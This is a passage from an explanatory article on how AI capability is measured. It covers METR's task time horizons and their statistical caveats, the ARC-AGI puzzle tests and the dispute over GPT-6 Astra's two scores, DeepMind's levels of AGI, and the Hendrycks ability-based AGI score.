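and each doubling of a task's length cuts GPT-5's odds of success by a little over two fifths. The same curve gives it a 98% chance on a one-minute task and 26% on an eight-hour task. Its 99% horizon would be only about half a minute. METR does not publish 99% horizons, because they would require many more very short tasks and a few faulty ones could distort the result.

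Two numbers, $\alpha$ and $\beta$, determine the whole curve, so the 80% horizon is not a separate measurement of reliability. METR (2026) notes that if a model starts to succeed at some very long tasks that it used to fail, the fitted curve flattens and the 80% horizon can drop, even though the model has not got worse at any task. *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* argues that the published 80% horizons are wrong by an order of magnitude.

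### What the horizon does not mean

The time horizon measures the difficulty of tasks by how long a person needs to complete them, though it is often mistaken for how long a model can keep working. GPT-5's horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes refers to human working time, and agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. An agent that worked all night and failed would not raise its horizon. Solving a thousand separate one-hour problems in a row would not raise it either, because METR counts that as a one-hour task done a thousand times.

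A 50% horizon also doesn't mean that every task of that length is a coin toss. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. This matters to anyone who plans to let the model try again. If each attempt were an independent coin toss, two attempts would succeed at least once 75% of the time. If GPT-5 succeeds half the time on the mixed third and never on the hopeless third, the figure is only

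$$\tfrac13+\tfrac13\times0.75\approx58\%.$$

Nguyen and Fithian found the same pattern across 26 systems. All of a model's attempts at a task had the same result in 83% of cases. If the attempts had been independent, this would have happened in about 60% of cases.

The people METR timed are skilled but new to each task. METR compares them to a new employee or a freelancer, and thinks that someone who already knew the project would usually be faster. The tasks are also tidier than most work, with complete instructions and a clear measure of success. METR says that an eight-hour horizon would not mean that AI could automate all jobs, and it expects horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across economically valuable tasks. Enthusiasts nevertheless share its graph of horizons over time as a sign that AI may soon replace much of the office workforce. Transformer's *Against the METR graph*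 criticises this use of the graph.

Perhaps the least obvious mistake is to treat 50% as the human level. People fail at these tasks too, especially the long ones, so a machine that succeeds half the time could be worse or better than they are. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* proposes a different horizon, the longest task at which a model is still more reliable than the people METR tested. If people have a success curve of the same form, the two curves cross where

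$$\log_2 t=\frac{\alpha_{\text{model}}-\alpha_{\text{people}}}{\beta_{\text{model}}-\beta_{\text{people}}}.$$

By this measure, horizons doubled every 1.9 months, compared with 6.8 months for the 50% horizon over the same period, and models would reach human-level reliability on tasks of any length in roughly 2026 or 2027.

This version is closer to the competition threshold but less stable. Suppose that $\beta$ is 0.6 for a model and 0.3 for people. An improvement that raises the model's $\alpha$ by 0.3 adds half a doubling to its 50% horizon but a full doubling to the crossing point. As the two slopes get closer, the same improvement moves the crossing point further, and once they are equal the curves never cross. Part of the very fast growth therefore comes from the formula. A small error in the people's curve would also move the crossing point by a similarly large amount.

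### The update of November 2026

By early 2026, METR was running out of tasks that the best models failed. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February, and METR put its 50% horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Ajeya Cotra of METR explains the wide interval in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). The test had 19 software engineering tasks that METR estimated would take people more than eight hours, and the model solved 14 of them at least some of the time. With so few failures, METR had little evidence of where the model's success rate dropped below half. Joel Becker of METR told Lee that adding or removing a single task could have changed an estimate of about 14½ hours to eight or twenty. METR began warning readers that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

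METR responded on 20 November with *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. In it, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report time horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. They estimate that horizons double about every 3.6 months.

Earlier estimates of the doubling time, most of them from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, depended on which tasks METR used and which years it counted.

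| Tasks | Models released | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Original, 170 tasks | 2019–2025 | 196 days (6.4 months) |
| Original, 170 tasks | Since 2023 | 165 days (5.4 months) |
| January 2026, 228 tasks | Since 2023 | 131 days (4.3 months) |
| January 2026, 228 tasks | Since 2024 | 89 days (2.9 months) |
| November 2026 update | Recent models | About 3.6 months |

The new figure is well within the range for recent years and much faster than the long-run trend. Starting from 27 hours, a year of doubling every 3.6 months leads to about 270 hours, while a year at the original pace leads to about 100. The data aren't enough to determine which pace to expect. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* shows that four reasonable kinds of growth curve fit the January data about equally well but give very different forecasts.

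Kinniment and colleagues also compared models directly with people, and found that models usually matched or beat the skilled people METR tested on its coding and optimisation tasks. In an optimisation task, the aim is to get the best result possible, with no fixed point at which the task is complete. When METR (2026) evaluated Claude Opus 5.5 before its release in September, one such task was a restricted version of a popular competition to train a small language model as quickly as possible.

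Models were weaker on tasks that need judgement. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, but the METR researchers who scored the designs considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Kinniment and colleagues report that models are improving on hard-to-score tasks too.

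A likely cause is reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results. It works best where a program can check the answer immediately, as in coding and mathematics, but nobody can quickly check whether a new research direction was a good choice. The poor designs would still be easier to interpret if they were compared with a human baseline, since many of the tests people propose are probably not useful either.

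### How the time allowed decides the winner

*RE-Bench* (2024), a METR experiment by Wijk, Lin and colleagues, showed how much the time limit matters in a direct contest between people and AI. The researchers set seven open-ended research tasks in machine learning, such as making a piece of code run faster. They tested AI agents built on leading models of the time, including Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1-preview. For comparison, 61 human experts made 71 attempts of eight hours each. The program that everyone started with scored 0, and a strong solution prepared by the researchers scored 1.

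| Total time per task | Who led | Size of the lead |
|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | Best AI agent | Four times the experts' score |
| 8 hours | Experts | Narrow |
| 32 hours, over several attempts | Experts | Twice the best agent's score |

The agents could write and test a solution more than ten times as fast as the experts. After two hours, many of the experts had probably done little more than read the code and try a first idea, so the expert score that the agents beat fourfold was low. The experts then kept improving, while the agents tended to get stuck.

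The agents did best when they divided a long budget into many short attempts and kept the best result. If one short attempt has a 10% chance of reaching a certain score, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts reaches it is

$$1-0.9^{k},$$

which is 34% for four attempts and 81% for sixteen. Extra time helps in this way even if the agent learns nothing between attempts, but the gains shrink, and the method only works when there is a score to pick the winner by. An expert in the sixth hour can use what went wrong in the second. By the standard of two hours, then, AI had already overtaken experts at this work in 2024, and by the standard of 32 hours it was only half as good.

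The crossover at around eight hours applies to that year's models. The longest time horizon has since grown from about one hour to 27 hours, and in November 2026 the models usually matched or beat the people METR tested at coding and optimisation. People might still overtake the models if given weeks to work, but testing this would be very expensive.

People now seldom do this kind of work without AI, which makes a fair contest harder to arrange. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot from that month in which each participant had eight hours of active work to speed up a program for training a model. Researchers randomly assigned each person Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 matched the others' eight-hour result in about 4.4 hours, which is 1.8 times as fast. The pilot measured how much a better assistant helps, but it did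 not test whether the people still added anything.

Giving a person and a machine the same number of hours also doesn't make the contest quite equal, because the machine can run many copies of itself in that time. A tester could instead give both sides the same amount of money, but the result would then depend on wages and the price of computing.

### Missing and uncertain human times

METR's estimates of task length depend on data about how long people take, and it has little of this data for long tasks. When METR enlarged its test in January 2026, the number of tasks lasting eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, but the number of these with measured human times fell from six to five. METR used estimates for the other 26. According to Nguyen and Fithian, 29% of tasks across the whole set had no usable human times, often because too few people had succeeded, so METR used an expert's estimate.

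METR's calculation then treats every human time as exact. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, repeated it in November with the uncertainty included. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The horizons themselves were much less secure. One person can be much faster than another at the same task, and a systematic error as large as that spread would multiply or divide every horizon by 2.3. If the same were true of the latest results, a horizon of 27 hours could be anything from 12 to 62. (Which people a machine ought to be compared with is a separate problem.)

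The trend survives because of the logarithm. If horizons double every $D$ months, then after $m$ months

$$\log_2 h=a+\frac{m}{D}.$$

If the people METR timed were twice as fast as typical professionals, correcting for this would double every human time and therefore every horizon. This would add 1 to $a$ and leave $D$ unchanged, so the line on the graph would move up without becoming steeper. The factor of 2.3 is about 1.2 doublings, so at the current rate it changes the date when models reach a given horizon by a little over four months.

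An error that grows with the length of the task would be more serious. If METR gave its hardest tasks to its most skilled people, those tasks would look shorter than they are for ordinary professionals, and the true trend would be faster than the published one. If experts overestimated how long the longest tasks take, the true trend would be slower. ErnestScribbler could not test for the effect of assigning more skilled people to harder tasks, and has asked METR for the data.

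METR introduces another error by averaging only the times of people who finished, since someone who gives up after six hours would have needed longer. When ErnestScribbler took the failed attempts into account, horizons rose by 28% to 47%. METR's main concern is the opposite, that its times are probably too long for experts who know the project.

The choice of tasks has affected METR's estimates more than the treatment of human times has. In the January revision, GPT-5's 50% horizon rose by 55%, to 214 minutes, while the estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%, though neither model had changed. The revision shortened the doubling time since 2023 by about a fifth, more than any of ErnestScribbler's corrections did.

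The time people need for a task may also be an uneven scale of its difficulty for AI. Nguyen and Fithian used AI systems' results to estimate how hard each task was for AI, then compared this with the time people needed. Difficulty rose fairly steadily with time over most of the range but hardly at all between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases and look equally large on METR's graph.

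Their analysis still supports the general trend. When they plotted each system's estimated ability without converting it into minutes, the points were almost identical to METR's after rescaling. METR's graph seems to be a good record of how much better models have become at this set of tasks. The conversion into human hours is less reliable, especially in other fields. METR found little connection between human time and AI success in tests of understanding video, and Mertens and colleagues found only a weak one in their large study of paid work.

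### When tasks take weeks

Timing people on longer tasks is the obvious way to measure stronger models, but it quickly becomes expensive. Lee reports that METR pays programmers at least $50 an hour, so one attempt at a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000, and the usual four at least $32,000. Lee also doubts that many experienced programmers would leave their jobs for weeks to take part.

Forecasts are hard to check for the same reason. In January 2026, Cotra predicted a best horizon of about 24 hours by the end of the year. After the result for Opus 4.6, Cotra called this much too conservative and guessed more than 100 hours. In November, METR reported 27 hours, which is close to the first forecast. But that figure comes from a different set of tasks, so it doesn't show that the second forecast was wrong for the kind of task Cotra had in mind.

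Cotra also questions whether a horizon makes sense for very long tasks. Several people can't usefully share the work of one small bug fix, because each step depends on the one before. A month of programming is easier to divide, and projects that take years of work nearly always consist of smaller pieces that people can do in parallel. If every long project were a collection of two-week tasks, a machine that could reliably do two weeks of work could make progress on a project of any size, and a longer horizon would mean little. Cotra doubts that long projects can be fully broken down this way, because dividing up a six-month project well enough might take two months and because teams do better when everyone understands the whole.

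One of Cotra's colleagues has suggested measuring long tasks by the calendar time a large team would need. A software project that takes one person 1,000 hours might take a team of twenty about 60 hours, including meetings. A mathematical conjecture that takes one person 1,000 hours of thought might take the team nearly as long, so it would count as much harder on this scale.

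## ARC-AGI: puzzles chosen because people find them easy

While METR measures progress with tasks that take skilled people longer and longer, the AI researcher François Chollet looks for tasks that almost anyone can do in a few minutes but machines can't. He uses them in the ARC-AGI series of tests (ARC stands for Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus), and proposes that AGI will have arrived when nobody can devise such tasks any more. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% or 99.9% on the newest version, depending on whether the test software let it keep its earlier reasoning.

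### Having a skill and learning one

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), Chollet argued that skill at a task is poor evidence of intelligence, because a developer can produce skill with enough training data or practice. Suppose two people play a card game equally well, one after three hands and the other after three thousand. A test of their current skill would give them the same score, though most of us would call the first a quicker learner. Go programs resemble the second player, since they become superhuman through millions of practice games.

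Chollet therefore defined intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills at unfamiliar tasks. He and Mike Knoop started the ARC Prize Foundation to run the tests. The foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) builds on Chollet's idea and defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can.

No tester can check every skill, so Chollet proposed a practical criterion in December 2024. According to the blog post *Merry Christmas from OpenAI*, the criterion is that AGI will be here when creating tasks "easy for regular humans but hard for AI becomes simply impossible". The comparison is deliberately with ordinary people, so a machine could meet the criterion while doing worse than specialists at every difficult job. The criterion is still demanding, because a machine fails if even one kind of task is easy for ordinary people but hard for it.

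### From coloured grids to unexplained games

Each puzzle in the first version, ARC-AGI-1, shows a few pairs of coloured grids, each made up of an input and an output. The solver must work out the rule that turns the input into the output and apply it to a new input. In one puzzle, the inputs show green lines on a black background. The outputs are the same, except that every black area completely enclosed by green is now yellow.

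Each puzzle has its own rule, so memorising old answers doesn't help much. The puzzles require no language or school knowledge, only ideas that psychologists think people have from early childhood, such as that objects persist and that a closed shape has an inside.

ARC-AGI-2, from March 2025, kept the grids but combined several rules in one puzzle or used symbols whose meaning the solver had to infer. People need about 300 seconds per puzzle, compared with 30 for the first version. ARC Prize made the change partly because it had found many of the original puzzles vulnerable to brute-force search, and solving a puzzle that way is weak evidence of intelligence.

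ARC-AGI-3, from March 2026, consists of 135 small games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press a few keys or click on a cell. Players aren't told what the keys do or how to win, so they have to find out by trying things, then apply what they learned in the early levels to the later ones. The designers rejected levels that a program pressing keys at random could beat more than once in 10,000 tries.

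| Version | Launched | What the solver must do | Early score | Later score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 2019 | Infer a rule from example grids | About 20% (2020) | 87.5% (December 2024) |
| ARC-AGI-2 | March 2025 | Infer and combine several rules | 3% or less (April 2025) | 92.5% (July 2026) |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | Learn a game without instructions | 0.5% (at launch) | 99.9% (September 2026) |

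### The price of o3's score

Language models grew enormously over five years but barely improved on the first version of ARC-AGI. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of work on the tests, finds that performance stayed below 20% until 2024. In December 2024, OpenAI announced o3, a model that reasons at length before it answers. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reports that o3 scored 75.7% within the test's $10,000 limit on computing costs, and 87.5% with 172 times as much computing.

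OpenAI did not publish the cost, so ARC Prize estimated it. Its first estimate for the cheaper setting was $20 a puzzle, which implies $20\times172=\$3{,}440$ for the more expensive one. The philosopher Toby Ord (2025) had argued that such costs made the result less impressive, and many people replied that the price would soon come down. In April 2025, Ord noted that it had gone up. ARC Prize had raised its estimate for the cheaper setting to $200, which put the higher score at roughly $30,000 a puzzle. Sherwood News' *OpenAI’s record-breaking test score might have cost $30,000 per puzzle* reports that ARC Prize also took that score off its chart, which showed only systems that cost less than $10,000 to run.

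In Chollet's definition, efficiency concerns how much *experience* a system needs, and o3 saw the same few examples as a person. Its cost of $30,000 for half a minute of human work was therefore a good reason to doubt that it was useful, but a weaker one to doubt that it could adapt to a new puzzle. A better reason for caution was that OpenAI had trained o3 on the public practice puzzles. The o3 model that OpenAI released in April 2025 was also different from the one tested earlier. In ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025), the released model scored 53% on the first version of the test at medium effort and no more than 3% on the second.

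Prices did eventually fall, as some had expected. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system, built on an open model, that scored 87.22% on the harder second version. It ran offline for twelve hours on four modest graphics chips.

Some of the progress on the first two versions probably came from training aimed at them. A developer can have a model generate and solve millions of similar puzzles, then train it on the solutions. While testing Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, ARC Prize noticed that the model's reasoning used the right colour names for the numbers in the grids, although the prompt mentioned neither the colours nor the test. Its training data evidently included a lot of ARC material. ARC Prize therefore made the private games in ARC-AGI-3 different from the public ones.

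### What a score of 100% means

To find out how well people play, ARC Prize invited nearly 500 members of the public to a testing centre in San Francisco. Each person played about nine games in 90 minutes, with no instructions and only one chance to see each game. ARC Prize paid them a fixed fee of $115 to $140, plus $5 for each game they finished. About ten people tried each game, and ARC Prize kept it only if at least two of them finished every level.

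For each level, ARC Prize ranks the people who completed it by how many actions they took. The median of these is the human baseline, $h$. A machine that completes the level in $a$ actions scores

$$S=\left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2.$$

A machine that needs twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25%, and one that needs ten times as many gets 1%. Reasoning between moves does not lower the score. Limits on the credit for beating the baseline keep the total from exceeding 100%.

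Later levels also count for more. In a game with five levels, the first has a weight of 1 and the last a weight of 5. A machine that finishes the first four in as many actions as people take, but never finishes the fifth, scores $(1+2+3+4)/15\approx67\%$. One that finishes all five but takes twice as many actions scores 25%.

On the forum LessWrong, momom2 complained that such rules guarantee high scores for people and punish anything slightly below human level. The rules are harsh, but they didn't create the gap between people and models at launch. ARC Prize stops a model once it has used five times the human number of actions on a level, so a model that finished every level at the slowest permitted pace would still score $(1/5)^2=4\%$. The best model at launch scored 0.5%, so it must have failed to finish most levels.

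The complaint is stronger for the human baseline. ARC Prize says people can solve 100% of the games, meaning that at least two people finished each one. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* lists 342 attempts at the 25 public games, of which 145 (42%) succeeded. In one game, two of fourteen players finished. A score of 100% therefore describes a hypothetical player who finishes every game at the median pace of those who succeeded. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the game logs that the average tester scored 48%.

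### Astra's two scores

The standard harness for ARC-AGI-3 keeps only the notes a model chooses to write down. OpenAI objected to this in July 2026, after its GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8%. The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time. It also dropped the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters. A frame has $64\times64=4{,}096$ cells, so even at one character per cell the record can hold only 42 frames, and some levels take more moves than that.

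OpenAI ran the model again with two settings it uses in its own products. One keeps the model's reasoning between moves, and the other summarises the record when it gets too long. On the public games, the score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

When Astra came out in September, ARC Prize tested it both ways on 55 private games. It calls the second set-up the "provider adapter" because it uses memory features that the model's provider designed. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives these scores for each level of reasoning effort.

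| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The two headline scores, 62.7% and 99.9%, come from different effort settings, but the gap is about as large when the setting is the same. With the adapter, the effort setting hardly affected the score. Better memory improved Astra's score more than raising effort from the lowest setting to the highest. The best run also cost less, at about $19,000 compared with $26,000.

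The model had also improved. On the standard harness, OpenAI's score went from 7.8% with Sol to 62.7% with Astra in two months.

With the adapter and maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient even after machines could finish the games, but found that once a leading model understands a game, it usually plays about as efficiently as a person.

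Two details of the human tests make this result a little less impressive. People earned $5 for each game they finished and nothing for saving moves, and they had about twenty minutes per game, so pressing a key to see what happened was often more sensible than thinking about it. Astra could reason at length before every move. It learned from less experience than people did, as Chollet's definition requires, but it cost about $340 a game even in the cheaper of the two headline runs, while each human attempt cost ARC Prize about $13 plus any bonus.

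### Which score is the fair comparison?

Both scores measure the model and its harness together, because a model can't play a game without software that controls its input and memory. This includes the 62.7% that The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* treats as the model's real score.

ARC Prize has good reasons to distrust special harnesses. In one of its early tests, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% on a version of one game without a harness and 97.1% with a harness from researchers at Duke University. On another game it scored 0% with and without it. The harness seems to have contained its designers' ideas about some kinds of game, which were useless in others. According to The Decoder, Chollet argues that ordinary people can do new tasks without help, so a general intelligence shouldn't need hand-crafted prompts.

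This argument doesn't count against the provider adapter, which contains no advice about the games. The adapter lets the model remember what it was thinking, as the people in San Francisco could. They didn't have to rely on a page of notes because their memories had been wiped after each key press. A very intelligent person with severe amnesia might play badly under those conditions.

The score with the adapter is therefore the fairer one to compare with human scores, although it slightly favours Astra. A stored record of past reasoning can be more exact than human memory, and the human testers had no paper to write on. On the other hand, people saw a picture while Astra received a grid of numbers. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) argues that perception matters more than planning in these games. If so, the number format was a real handicap for Astra.

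The standard harness is better for comparing different companies' models, because every model gets the same simple interface. ARC Prize also thinks a future AGI should be able to win under those conditions, and it now reports both scores. Even the lower score may be above the ordinary human level, because OpenAI's estimate of 48% for the average tester comes from the public games, and ARC Prize says the private ones are harder for both people and machines.

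### Why a full score does not prove AGI

By late November 2026, ARC Prize's *Results* listed scores above 97% on ARC-AGI-3 for models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The test is saturated for the strongest models, though it still separates weaker ones.

OpenAI launched Astra with talk of an AGI era, but ARC Prize declined to call the model AGI. When ARC Prize launched the test, it had warned that a full score would not prove a system was AGI. The games have a narrow format, fixed rules and a definite end, while the real world is open-ended and people often have to decide what counts as winning. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026), also called the result impressive but expected many failures on open-ended tasks. According to Pixel Magazine's *GPT-6 Astra baralha benchmarks, mas acelera previsão de AGI* (2026), Chollet took the result as a sign that progress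 was twice as fast as expected, and brought an AGI forecast forward.

Chollet had been just as cautious about the first version. He wrote in January 2025, in a remark that the programmer Simon Willison quotes, that failing it showed a near-total inability to handle unfamiliar situations, but that passing it was rather little indication of how close a system was to human intelligence. Turing took the opposite view of the imitation game, treating only a pass as informative.

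### Can anyone tell when no such tasks exist?

Chollet's criterion for AGI is that no task exists that is easy for people and hard for machines. Finding one such task is enough to show that AGI has not arrived, but failing to find one, even after many attempts, cannot show that it has.

Suppose a machine fails a share $f$ of the games that ARC Prize's studio might design. Its chance of winning all 55 private games is $(1-f)^{55}$, which drops to 5% when $f$ is about 5.3%. Winning all 55 is therefore good evidence that the machine would fail fewer than about one in twenty games of this kind. It gives no such figure for kinds of task the designers never thought of.

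People can easily overlook a task that is easy for them but hard for AI. The Go program KataGo's trouble with rings of stones, for example, went unnoticed for years. If ARC Prize's designers ran out of ideas for new puzzles, it would be hard to tell how much this reflected the abilities of machines and how much it reflected the limits of the designers' imagination.

The criterion can also be too strict. People find French's questions about teddy bears and dry leaves easy because they have lived human lives. A very capable machine might never answer such questions as people do, and under the criterion's literal wording it would then never count as AGI. ARC Prize avoids this problem by leaving culture and language out of its puzzles, but this makes the criterion it applies in practice narrower than the one Chollet stated.

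The sceptics' charge that new versions move the goal whenever a machine gets near it seems mostly unfair so far. Chollet published the criterion before the second and third versions came out, and under it, testers keep making new tasks until they can't. The paper on the third version does, however, describe the gap between AI and people as a moving target by definition.

The charge may soon become fairer, because ARC Prize is considering how its next tests could measure recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves itself, and open-ended innovation. Neither is easy for ordinary people. If the next version includes tasks that most visitors to the testing centre couldn't do, it will no longer test the 2024 criterion, and the change would suggest that short, closed puzzles of the old kind have become hard to find.

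The best reply to the sceptics is that each version exposed a real weakness. Before 2024, language models were improving on most other tests but could not work out an unfamiliar rule that a person sees in half a minute. Models that reason before answering then made the first large gains on these puzzles. The third version also seems to measure something the second doesn't. In October 2026, a version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 78.1% on ARC-AGI-2 and only 5.8% on ARC-AGI-3. The harness may explain some gaps of this size, as it partly did for Sol, but Sol still scored only 38.3% on the easier public games when its reasoning was retained.

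How long each version lasted may be more informative than a judgement about whether new tasks have become impossible to devise. The first lasted about five years, until o3. Models passed 90% on the second within sixteen months, and Astra reached 99.9% on the third in less than six months. Companies now put far more effort into these tests than anyone did in 2019, which partly explains the shorter intervals.

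## Human percentiles: ranking a machine among people

Few readers could judge a score of 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3, but almost everyone understands what it means to do better than nine people in ten. Researchers have therefore proposed ranking machines among people. A machine's rank depends on the people it is compared with, so the same machine can rank near the top of one group and near the bottom of another.

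### DeepMind's levels of AGI

In *Position: Levels of AGI*, Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) reviewed nine earlier definitions of AGI and replaced the single threshold with a grid. One axis is *performance*, how well a system does a task compared with people. The other is *generality*, the range of tasks on which it reaches that standard, rated as either narrow or general.

| Level | Performance | Narrow examples | General examples in 2023 |
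|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | Equal to an unskilled person or somewhat better | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini |
| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa | None |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, the image generator DALL-E 2 | None |
| 4. Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None |
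| 5. Superhuman | Better than everyone | Stockfish, the protein-structure program AlphaFold | None |

From level 2 upwards, the percentiles refer only to adults who have the relevant skill. A test of written English, for example, compares the machine with people who are literate and fluent in English. Todd's *Do we already have AGI?* supports this choice on practical grounds, because employers hire specialists rather than picking people at random.

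A machine's percentile depends heavily on which people it is compared with. Suppose that 20 adults in a group of 1,000 can translate from Finnish, and that a machine does it better than 12 of them. It also beats the 980 who know no Finnish, so it outperforms 99.2% of the whole group but only 60% of the translators. On DeepMind's scale, which compares machines with skilled adults, this machine is competent, although it would look exceptional if ranked against the whole group.

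The framework rates a general system at the highest level it reaches on *most* cognitive tasks, including learning new skills. In September 2023, Morris and colleagues judged that leading chatbots were competent at short essays and simple coding but only emerging at most other tasks, such as mathematics and getting facts right. They therefore classed the chatbots as "emerging AGI". According to Todd, an update in 2025 still found no competent AGI. In September 2026, Shane Legg, who co-wrote the framework, also thought it was too early to declare AGI, according to a Financial Times article cited in 凤凰网科技's *DeepMind联合创始人警告* (2026).

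The levels help sort out some disagreements. Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig argued in 2023 that chatbots were already AGI because they could handle so many kinds of task. DeepMind's grid puts their definition at level 1 and the one in OpenAI's charter at level 4. People who accept different definitions can agree about everything a chatbot does and still disagree about whether it is AGI.

Level 5, performing better than everyone, is harder to define than the lower levels. If skill follows a normal distribution, the 90th percentile is 1.28 standard deviations above the median and the 99th is 2.33 above it, however many people take the test. The score needed to beat everyone rises with the number of people. The best person in a thousand is about 3.1 standard deviations above the median, and the best in a million about 4.8. Taken literally, level 5 also allows no exceptions, so a Go program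 that beats every professional would no longer qualify once one person learned to trap it.

The scheme also lacks a list of tasks. Morris and colleagues call their placements approximate and say that unambiguous ones would need a standard benchmark. Without one, two testers who counted different tasks could agree on every percentile and still disagree about whether a machine has reached level 2 on most tasks. A competent AGI would also have a wider range of skills than anyone alive, as would a machine that passed Nilsson's employment test.

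### Ten abilities and one score

*A Definition of AGI*, by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety and 32 co-authors, bases its list of tasks on the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which psychologists developed by studying which test scores tend to rise and fall together. The theory has a general ability at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning and memory below it, and dozens of narrow abilities below those. Most intelligence tests given to individuals now follow it to some extent. One version of the theory has 16 broad abilities, and according to *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026), Hendrycks and colleagues dropped six physical or sensory ones and defined ten machine abilities from the rest.

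Each ability is worth 10 of the 100 points. To test long-term memory, for example, a person might ask the machine to summarise the ending of a draft novel that it read the day before. One reasoning task is a card-sorting test from clinical psychology, in which the participant must work out an unstated rule when told only "right" or "wrong". The table gives the scores.

| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
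|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory: storing new information | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory: retrieving information | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

These scores are old, and much more capable systems have appeared since GPT-5, so 57% does not measure current AI. The project's website still lists only these two models, and *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution*, published in November 2026, took its figures for a frontier model from the same table.

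Hendrycks and colleagues say that a score of 100% represents somebody who has mastered everything on the list, which goes well beyond having a degree. Many graduates would presumably fall short of it, perhaps on mental rotation or calculus, so a machine at 90% could be ahead of most of the people the definition seems to describe.

The total can also hide a complete failure. Suppose that machine A scores 100% on nine abilities and 0% on storing new memories, while machine B scores 90% on all ten. Their averages are

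$$\frac{9\times100+0}{10}=90\%\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{10\times90}{10}=90\%.$$

Machine B is slightly below the standard at everything. Machine A could explain a client's tax problem perfectly one day and not remember the client the next. Hendrycks and colleagues give a similar example and recommend reporting the whole profile along with the total. In *From Checklists to Clusters*, Reynolds (2025) also objects to the equal weights. A machine that scores 90% on speed earns nine points towards AGI even if it remembers nothing, although speed can't make up for the lack of memory.

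*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) proposes a different way of combining the scores, so that strong abilities cannot compensate fully for missing ones. The simplest formula with this property is the geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores together and takes the tenth root:

$$G=\left(x_1x_2\cdots x_{10}\right)^{1/10}.$$

With the geometric mean, machine B still gets 90%, but machine A gets zero. This formula is too sensitive to small differences near zero. GPT-5 also gets zero, but would have got about 39% if it had scored 1% on storing memories. No tester could measure memory precisely enough to justify such a jump. The profile is a better guide than either kind of average, though it can't be reported as a single number.

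It is unclear what the zero for memory means. Developers often make up for a model's lack of long-term memory by feeding it a long record of earlier work. *A Definition of AGI* calls this a "capability contortion", in which a strength disguises a weakness, and says it is expensive and breaks down over days or weeks. But if a chatbot looks up its notes and summarises yesterday's novel correctly, it has passed the behavioural test. Whether the notes count as part of the machine is the same question that divided OpenAI and ARC Prize over Astra's two scores. Chen (2026), in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, warns that "memory" means different things for people and machines, since we can buy more of it for a computer. The zero therefore partly reflects how OpenAI had set up GPT-5 as a product.

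### Levels for the whole of humanity

Romero and colleagues propose comparing machines with everyone alive instead of with skilled or educated adults. On their scales, about one person in $B^L$ would succeed at a task of level $L$ (that is, $L=-\log_B p$, where $p$ is the share who would succeed). With $B=10$ and a population of about eight billion, about 800 million people would succeed at level 1 and about eight at level 9.

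| Level | Share who would succeed | Number of people |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Everyone | 8 billion |
| 1 | 1 in 10 | 800 million |
| 2 | 1 in 100 | 80 million |
| 3 | 1 in 1,000 | 8 million |
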